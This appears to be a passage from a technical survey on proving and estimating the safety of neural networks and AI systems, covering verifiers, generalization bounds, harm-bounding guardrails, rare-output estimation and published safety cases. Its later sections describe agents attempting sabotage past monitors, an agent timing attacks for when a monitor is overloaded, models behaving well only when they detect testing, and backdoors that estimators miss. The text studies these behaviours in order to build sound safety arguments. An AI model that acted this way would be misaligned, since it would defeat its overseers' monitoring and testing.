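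Treating several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues show this for a relaxation that spans 90% of the layers by inserting layers that pass their input on unchanged, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for the relaxation to span both. The bounds become exact if the verifier splits the inputs into regions that stay convex through every layer. This never takes more regions than a single-unit relaxation needs in the worst case, and sometimes takes exponentially fewer.

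These theorems show that bad networks exist, but not that ordinary networks are like them. Training can also avoid the bad ones, which is how certified training gets its best results from the loosest bounds. Mao and colleagues recommend using relaxations inside branch and bound, as the leading tools already do, and trying multi-neuron relaxations there.

### How generalization bounds stopped being vacuous

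Learning theorists have struggled with vacuous bounds for decades. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's average error on new examples, calculated from its error on the training examples. A common form is

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is false, and L is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The formula comes from a union bound over the about 2ᴸ models that have L-bit descriptions. The bound has to hold for all of them at once because training might have picked any one.

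A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write out. With 60,000 training examples, the square-root term in the bound is about 13.6, so the bound allows an error of 1,360%. Reducing that term to 10 percentage points would require describing the network in about 1,700 bits.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. If many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, the weights only need to be described roughly. They searched for a wide region of good settings and bounded the error of a network that draws its weights at random from that region for each prediction. On a two-class version of the handwritten-digit task, the bounds on the error rate were 16% to 22%.

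Testing the same networks on held-out digits gave an upper bound of about 3% on their error, so nobody needed the new bounds to find out how well the networks worked. The new bounds matter as an explanation because they show that a measurable property of the trained network, the width of the region around it, is enough to guarantee that it learned more than its training examples.

The usual measure for language models is the loss, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token of real text, so lower is better. Random guessing among V tokens gives a loss of log₂ V bits, or 15.62 for GPT-2's vocabulary, and researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than that. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, reached a bound of 12.12 bits for a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained in a very compressible form.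 That version had a measured loss of 10.53 on new text, and its output was often ungrammatical. The ordinary version had a much lower loss, 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous.

Much of this trouble came from counting each document as one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous, and got informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, stored at two to four bits per weight. However, these bounds only limit the average loss on new next tokens drawn for the beginnings of the training texts, and don't cover texts with new beginnings.

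Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies. They measure loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds at most 1.8, for a guaranteed loss of about 3.8, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. The training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, the guaranteed loss to about 45, and random guessing to 50,000. The bound is loose but far from vacuous, because it guarantees a loss well below that of random guessing.

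More data alone can make an uninformative bound informative. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound for GPT-2 small of 20.11 bits with 32,000 calibration samples, which is no better than guessing, and 14.84 bits with 200,000, which is better.

The best recent bounds for models with about a billion parameters come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new way of describing a model. A student model proposes its own training texts using random numbers that anyone can regenerate, and a teacher model trained on real data picks which proposal the student learns from. The description of the student needs to record only the teacher's picks, because anyone who has them can replay the training. The picks take few bits to record when the two models nearly agree. The description comes to roughly one bit per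 parameter, and the bounds become tighter as the models grow, but they hold only for the student, not for the teacher.

These bounds limit a model's average loss on ordinary text, not how safely it behaves. A model can predict ordinary text extremely well and still explain how to make a poison when someone asks. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant than bounding its loss on text written by others.

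### Bounding harm across theories of the world

A bound on harm needs some account of what an action will do, and people often have several accounts that fit the evidence. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action against all the plausible ones. Suppose a system has a list of theories, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. If the true theory is on the list, it can lose support through bad luck, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if the cutoff α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays above the cutoff forever, and

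true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory above the cutoff

A guardrail could block every action for which the right-hand side is too high.

For example, say the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so the cutoff has to be just under 0.05%. A laboratory robot is about to mix two liquids that nobody has mixed before. Almost every theory predicts that nothing will happen, but one with a probability of 0.1% predicts that the mixture is certain to explode. That theory's probability is above the cutoff, so the bound on the probability of harm is 100%, and the guardrail blocks the action. Averaging over the theories would have given 0.1%.

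More evidence can remove the false alarm by making the alarming theory less probable, but only if that theory makes different predictions about something the robot can observe safely. If it agrees with ordinary chemistry about every experiment except this one, no other experiment will count against it. The guardrail will then keep blocking this action, along with many other new ones, because someone can nearly always write down a theory in which a new action is disastrous. To keep the guardrail from blocking every new action, the prior has to give contrived theories very little probability.

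The operators could raise the cutoff to 0.2%, which would drop the alarming theory. With δ still at 5%, the guarantee would then require the true theory's prior to be above 4%. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows that prior. The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Even so, the proposal makes the downside of caution explicit, because the cutoff determines which theories can block an action.

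In 2025, Bengio and other colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. It could also serve as a guardrail of this general kind by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm. The plan would still need a way to compute such probabilities for realistic theories of the world.

### Estimates that presume independence

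When every guaranteed bound is vacuous, one option is to give up the guarantee and make a best guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' informal rule of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

Suppose harm occurs only when two safeguards both fail, and each fails on 1% of inputs. The best upper bound from these facts is 1%, because the two might fail on exactly the same inputs. Assuming the failures are independent gives an estimate of 0.01%. If an analyst discovers that both safeguards rely on the same list of banned words, that estimate should rise.

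The gain is larger when many errors add up. If each of 100 layers contributes an error of up to 0.01 in either direction, the worst-case total is 1. If the errors are independent and average zero, the total will usually be no more than about 0.1. In their work on compact proofs, Gross and his co-authors suggested moving to heuristic estimates because of this kind of slack.

Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and any arguments about it and returns an estimate. Unlike a proven result, the estimate could move up or down when a new argument is added. They list properties that a sensible estimator should have and report that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether an estimator can allow the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without also allowing spurious arguments. *Towards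 a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because its estimate should already correct for any error it can predict.

Meanwhile, researchers have tested simpler methods on a concrete task. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small language models produce a particular token that is too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. They compared two approaches:

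- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects for having favoured them.
- Activation extrapolation looks at the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would produce the token. One version splits each activation into two parts and presumes that the parts are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 1,000 samples give a million combinations.

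On two of the models, the better importance sampler, which searches for real inputs, had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.2, where lower is better. The pairing method, which presumes independence, did worse, with scores of 3.8 and 4.9, but it did better than a method that always gave the same answer, which scored 6.5 and 6.9.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that importance sampling over inputs and extrapolation tend to err in opposite directions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input, so its estimate is zero and it misses the behaviour. The extrapolation methods mostly overestimate, which causes false alarms. They transform the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated,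 even though x determines x².

The same paper argues that the score used to compare methods should reflect the consequences of both kinds of error, and proposes a new family of scores that do. It also describes estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. For instance, a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine stages with a probability of one in ten each, which is high enough to measure.

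Such estimates are easiest to justify for large models, where the alternative is often a guarantee that rules nothing out. An estimate of one in a million, even if off by a factor of ten either way, is more useful than a proof that the probability is at most 1. An estimate can also provide warning of a behaviour that no test has yet produced, which is the aim of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues for the worst prompts.

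The objection is that these estimates are least reliable where safety matters most. A backdoor, for example, is a set of conditions that someone has arranged to coincide. An estimator that treats the conditions as independent will multiply their probabilities and give the harmful behaviour a probability near zero, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can produce it every time. Defenders of the approach can reply that a good estimator would revise its estimate once given an explanation of how the backdoor works. But someone has to find that explanation, and failing to find one doesn't show that there is no backdoor.

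Whether an estimate is acceptable depends partly on how its errors would be discovered. If a developer uses estimates to choose which of a thousand rare behaviours to investigate first, later tests will expose many of the errors with little harm done. But a developer who uses an estimate to rule out a catastrophe may not learn that it was too low until the catastrophe happens.

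## Combining methods that err in opposite directions

When a guaranteed bound is too loose to settle a question, a method that errs in the opposite direction may help. A proof puts an upper limit on how badly a system can behave and a test puts a lower limit, so the true worst case should lie between them. This works only under conditions that are easy to overlook when the two results come from different teams.

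### When two bounds enclose the truth

An upper and a lower bound enclose the true value if they concern the same property, the same inputs and the same system. Suppose engineers want to know the longest distance a car could need to stop from 20 metres per second. They prove that 40 metres is always enough on a dry road, where the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared. A test driver on a wet road then takes 38 metres. The worst case may lie outside the range of 38 to 40 metres on both surfaces, because the two figures come from different conditions. If the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the worst case there is 67 metres. On a dry road it may be only 35 metres, because the analysis may have underestimated the brakes.

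Here the inputs differed. The bracket would fail in the same way if the test had included the driver's reaction time and the analysis had not, or if a mechanic had replaced the brakes between the test and the analysis. The mistake would be visible in the numbers only if the lower bound were above the upper bound, and 38 is below 40.

The tests and the proof don't have to cover exactly the same inputs, though. The tests must stay within the conditions in question, and the proof must cover all of them. For example, if the question covers all speeds up to 20 metres per second, a test at 15 still gives a valid lower bound, and a proof for all speeds up to 25 still gives a valid upper bound.

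### Averages and piles of passed tests

The midpoint of two bounds is a poor estimate of the true error because it depends on how loose each method is. A worse verifier would raise the midpoint without any change to the network. For Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, the bounds on the error were 6.06% and 23.29%, which gives a midpoint of 14.7%. The exact solver lowered the upper bound to 11.38%, so the true error cannot be 14.7%.

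A million tests together still under-approximate the set of possible behaviours, just as each test does alone. They amount to a proof only if they cover every allowed input, or if a proven bound, such as a valid Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change between a tested input and the untested inputs near it.

Over-approximations can be combined by taking their overlap, which still contains all of the system's possible behaviours because each over-approximation does. Suppose a program must never output 4 or 7. One analysis proves that the output is between 0 and 5, and another proves that it is odd. The first leaves 4 possible and the second leaves 7 possible, but together they rule out both.

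### Counterexample-guided refinement

A proof attempt and a test can also correct each other. When an over-approximation contains a violation, a tool can replay it on the real system to find out whether it is a false alarm, and use any false alarm to tighten the approximation. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this for systems with finitely many states:

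1. The tool sorts the states into groups. It draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second.
2. It looks for a path of arrows from a starting group to a forbidden one. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. If there is a path, the tool replays it by computing which real states a run could be in at each step.
4. If some run can follow the whole path, the tool reports a real violation.
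5. Otherwise it splits the group where the replay got stuck, so that this path disappears, and returns to step 2.

The groups over-approximate the system because a path may enter a group at one state and leave it from another, which no real run can do. In an example from the paper, a variable takes the values 1 to 12, in groups of three. Suppose the system can start at 1, 2 or 3, and that 10, 11 and 12 are forbidden. The tool finds a path through all four groups and replays it:

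| Group | States a real run can be in |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1, 2, 3 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 4, 5, 6 |
| {7, 8, 9} | 9 |
| {10, 11, 12} | None |

The arrow into the forbidden group comes from state 7, but no run reaches 7. Runs reach 9, which doesn't lead to the forbidden group. The tool therefore separates 9 from 7 and 8. After this split, no path of arrows leads to a forbidden state, which proves the system safe.

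State 8 could have gone with either of the others, since no run reaches it and it doesn't lead to the forbidden group. In larger systems there are many ways to split a group, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard. Their tool uses a faster rule that may create more groups than necessary. The tool still finishes if every possible counterexample is a path or a loop, because in the worst case each group ends up with a single state and the analysis is exact.

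They tried the tool on a Fujitsu multimedia processor whose description was about 10,000 lines long. Two other verification tools had failed on it. The new tool initially ignored 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined its groups three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

### Letting tests guide the proof

Refinement can be slow when a program contains a long loop. Suppose a program reads a number *a*, runs a loop 1,000 times without changing *a*, and then reaches an error if *a* is zero or negative. A refinement tool first checks a path that skips the loop, then one that runs it once, and so on. It can take 1,000 refinements to find the bug, which a single test with *a* = −5 would reveal.

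*SYNERGY* (Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues, 2006) avoids this by running tests while building the proof. The tool takes a suspected path to the error and finds the last group on it that any test has reached. It then tries to construct an input that gets one group further. If it succeeds, it runs the program on that input, which may trigger the error. If no such input exists, it splits the last group reached, because the program cannot follow the suspected path beyond that point.

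In the loop example, the tool might start with a = 45. That one test goes through all 1,000 rounds and stops just short of the error. To get one step further, a must be zero or negative, so the tool tries −5 and finds the bug. On other programs, the tests never reach the error and the splits eventually produce a proof, while on some the tool runs forever.

Researchers call this may–must analysis. A "may" analysis over-approximates what a program may do, and a "must" analysis collects things it certainly can do. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to programs with many procedures. For each procedure, the paper's tool, SMASH, stores proofs that certain results are impossible and incorrectness triples showing that certain results are reachable.

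One of their examples shows how a proof can save a search for bugs. The program reaches an error if foo(0, j) returns 1:

```
foo(i, j):
    if (j > 0) return bar(i) + 1;
    else return i + 1;
```

The procedure bar is long and complicated, but SMASH has already proved that bar(0) never returns 0. The first branch therefore cannot return 1, and SMASH can skip the many paths through bar. The second branch returns 0 + 1, so any j of zero or less triggers the error. Tests can save work on proofs too, because SMASH doesn't try to prove a line of code unreachable if a test has already reached it.

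Godefroid and colleagues checked 85 properties on 69 Windows Vista device drivers. An earlier may–must method that stored nothing about procedures took 117 hours and ran out of time on 61 checks, while SMASH took 44 hours and ran out of time on nine. Part of the gain comes from reusing stored results, but SMASH also beat versions that stored only one kind of fact. On average, 32% of the stored facts used in a proof were "must" facts, and 36% of those used to find a bug were proofs that something was impossible.

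### One triple for both verdicts

Tools like SMASH keep their proofs and their tests in separate records. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2023), in *A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic*, put both into a single triple. Their Local Completeness Logic works with a chosen abstract domain, such as intervals. Let A(q) be the smallest description in the domain that contains the set q. If the logic proves [p] c [q], then

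q ⊆ post(c, p) ⊆ A(q)

post(c, p) is the set of final states that the code c can reach from p. The logic guarantees that q contains only these states and that A(q) is the smallest description in the domain that contains all of them. So q cannot leave out any state in post(c, p) that would make A(q) larger.

This is enough to decide any specification that the domain can express. Suppose the specification is an interval. If q lies inside it, so does A(q), because A(q) is the smallest interval containing q. A(q) contains all the real outcomes, so the program is correct. If some member of q lies outside the specification, that member is a real violation.

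*Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues) gives an example in which x starts at 1 or 999. The program then repeats a step any number of times, either subtracting 1 from x if x is positive or adding 1 if x is below 1,000. The logic can prove a triple with q = {0, 2, 1000}. The smallest interval containing these three values is [0, 1000], so x never exceeds 1,000. The values 0 and 2 are counterexamples to the claim that x is always at least 100. The three values are therefore enough to decide any claim that x stays within a given interval, even though the program has 1,001 possible outcomes. They aren't enough to decide the claim that x never equals 500, because the values it allows don't form an interval. That claim is false, but none of the three values is a counterexample.

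To prove a triple, an analyst has to show that the domain is precise enough at each step for the given inputs. Replacing the inputs with the smallest interval around them must not enlarge the interval that results from the step. This condition fails for the absolute value of x when x can be either −7 or 7. The result is always 7, but the interval [−7, 7] also contains 0, so interval analysis returns [0, 7]. The condition holds if all the inputs are negative.

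When the condition fails, the analyst can add a description to the domain and try again, much as one splits a group in counterexample-guided refinement. But the new description may invalidate an earlier step, and the repairs may never end. A proof in the logic gives a reliable verdict in both directions, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find one.

### Input regions bounded from inside and outside

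Neural network verifiers usually check whether a property holds for every input in a region. If it doesn't, an operator may still want to know where it does hold. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the set of inputs that lead to a given output between an inner and an outer region. The network is guaranteed to give that output everywhere in the inner region and nowhere outside the outer one.

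The method uses linear relaxation. Suppose a network chooses a parking space for a car based on the car's position x, and m(x) is the margin by which it prefers space 1 to space 2. The relaxation gives linear lower and upper bounds on m. Where the lower bound is positive, the network certainly prefers space 1, and where the upper bound is negative, it certainly prefers space 2. The method does this for every rival space, then splits the input region and repeats the process until the two regions closely match the true ones, as branch and bound does for a single worst case.

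On a parking task with four spaces, the inner regions averaged 94.5% of the true area and the outer regions averaged 108.1%. Each took about 1.1 seconds to compute, compared with 3,175 seconds for an exact method.

The two regions support different claims. Suppose the network must choose space 1 in at least 90% of a square. An inner region that covers 92% of the square proves that it does, and an outer region that covers only 85% disproves it. An outer region that covers 95% does neither, because the relaxation may have added some of that area.

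Images are harder. For a handwritten digit in which an attacker can change a 7 × 7 patch of pixels in one corner, the inner region covered 86% of the true region after six seconds. For an 8 × 7 patch, it covered only 21% after 11 minutes. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues attribute such limits to the problem's #P-hardness, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. They propose regions that are correct with high probability rather than with certainty.

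### Multiplying bounds along a chain

The last two sections dealt with single bounds, but an argument that an AI system is safe usually combines several. Suppose an AI agent causes harm only if it attempts sabotage and a monitor misses the attempt. Then, for each task,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(miss given attempt)

An upper bound on harm needs an upper bound on both factors. Say the agent makes no attempt in 3,000 trials, and the monitor misses none of 300 staged attempts. By the 3/n rule, the attempt rate is below 0.001 and the miss rate is below 0.01, each with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong is at most 5% + 5%, so with at least 90% confidence

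P(harm) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Testing the whole system 3,000 times without seeing harm would have given an upper bound of only 0.001 on the probability of harm per task. Splitting the question lowers that bound a hundredfold, to 0.00001, because staged attempts are much easier to collect than real ones. The lower bound still allows an average of up to ten harmful outcomes per million tasks.

The extra precision requires that the 3,000 trials represent the tasks the agent will get in use and that the 300 staged attempts represent the attempts it would really make. The first requirement can be relaxed if the mismatch between trials and use has a known limit. If no kind of task is more than five times as common in use as in the trials, the attempt rate in use is at most five times the rate in the trials, and the bound on harm rises to 0.00005. Kaur points out that without such a limit, a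 clean test places no upper bound on harm in use.

Now suppose a red team got past the monitor in 1% of its attempts. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 gives 0.00001 again, but this time the product is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of harm. The red team may have missed the best attacks, so a capable agent may get past the monitor far more than 1% of the time. If the agent attempts sabotage in 0.05% of tasks and gets past the monitor half the time, the true rate of harm is 0.00025, or 25 times the calculated figure. If the agent never attempts sabotage, the true rate is zero.

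Lower bounds on both factors give a lower bound on harm. Multiplying an upper bound on one factor by a lower bound on the other gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on harm. If the calculation uses the monitor's detection rate instead of its miss rate, the analyst needs a lower bound on detection to get an upper bound on harm, because harm falls as detection rises.

### Mixed directions in published safety cases

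Published safety cases for frontier AI mostly make such arguments in words, but their claims still bound the risk from above or below. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave an upper bound when it concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied the assessment to future models within a stated scope.

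METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

In a separate report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In the terms used for verifiers, this finding changes the verdict from "safe" to "unknown", but it does not mean that the risk is high.

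The table labels the direction of the main claims.

| Claim or evidence | What the argument needs from it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of public use brought no major incidents | An upper bound on the risk of sabotage | At most an upper bound on incidents that people would have noticed by then |
| Weeks of public use brought no dramatic new capability | An upper bound on capability | A lower bound: what users managed to elicit |
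| The 2025 assessment covers future models in scope | An upper bound for models that nobody has tested | An upper bound only if the scope limits whatever makes a model dangerous |
| The R&D assessment covers less capable models | An upper bound for weaker models | An upper bound, if the one for Opus 4.6 holds and the others are weaker in every way that matters |

The directions are mixed in the first two rows, where a search that found nothing supports a claim of safety. The evidence still has some value, because weeks of heavy use would probably have exposed any common and visible fault. But a saboteur tries to stay hidden, and the harm in question may come much later, so the absence of incidents is weakest as evidence about the cases that matter most. METR did not present the record as proof, and it stated how much it relied on the record, which let readers who disagreed discount that evidence.

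Incidents raise the lower bound on danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later risk report, in which Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty. This response is reasonable because an incident doesn't refute an upper bound that allowed for it, but is a reason to recheck the assumptions behind the bound.

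The article's headline illustrates another way for a chain to fail, because 133 million chats never went through the filters. However rarely the filters miss a dangerous request in the chats they check, their miss rate for those 133 million is effectively 100%. Any bound on harm from those chats has to come from the other factors, such as how likely a contractor is to seek help with a weapon.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for frontier safety cases to follow established practice in safety engineering, including updating the argument throughout a system's life. It gives an example diagram that connects a top-level goal, through smaller goals, to the evidence for each. Anyone drawing such a diagram could mark the direction of error on every link, which would make it easy to spot an argument that mixes errors in opposite directions.

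### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often put several safeguards in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks, together they miss 0.01% only if their failures are independent.

Suppose 2% of attacks are in a language that neither classifier handles well. Each classifier misses half of those attacks and none of the others, so each misses 1% overall. Even if their mistakes within that language are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is

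0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%

That is 50 times the figure from simple multiplication. A third classifier with the same weakness would leave 0.25%, while simple multiplication gives 0.0001%.

Developers can multiply the two classifiers' miss rates if they measure the second rate only on attacks that got past the first classifier. Here that rate is 50%, so the joint miss rate is 1% × 50% = 0.5%. Developers can also test the two classifiers as a single system. If none of 30,000 independent attacks gets past both, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the joint miss rate for attacks of that kind is below 0.01%. This test requires no assumption about how the classifiers' failures are related.

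An intelligent adversary makes failures coincide on purpose. Suppose a monitor misses everything during the 1% of the time when it is overloaded and catches everything otherwise. Attempts staged at random times will show a miss rate of about 1%. An agent that can tell when the monitor is overloaded will wait for that moment, and the monitor will miss 100% of its attempts. The factor in the chain is the miss rate on the attempts the agent chooses to make, which random staging can badly underestimate.

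The tests can also fail together. If a model detects that it is being tested and chooses to behave well, that one choice may produce all 3,000 clean trials. Kaur argues that all such tests combined then give no more evidence about whether the model is safe than its chosen policy does. An unsafe model may choose the same policy under test as a safe one, and then further tests of the same kind add no evidence.

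### Can anyone calculate the total?

Much of the evidence in a safety case has no known error rate. Nobody knows how often an interpretability study overlooks a dangerous mechanism, or how much weeks of use without incident should count against a weak argument about capability. Some people therefore hold that only informal judgement can weigh all the evidence together, and that a formula would make guesses look more precise than they are. As a partial alternative, Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could show, and rejecting any safety case that claims more confidence than all the pieces together could justify. But Kaur has not worked out how to add up these limits, and doubts that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

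The objection is right about the weights, but checking the direction of an error doesn't require them. Experts may disagree about how reassuring a failed attack is, but the attack's success rate is still not a valid upper bound. Deciding whether the tests resemble real use also requires judgement. A safety case can state that judgement as a separate premise, such as "no kind of task will be more than five times as common in use as in our trials". A reviewer who disputes the factor of five can replace it with 50 and see that the bound on harm rises from 0.00005 to 0.0005.
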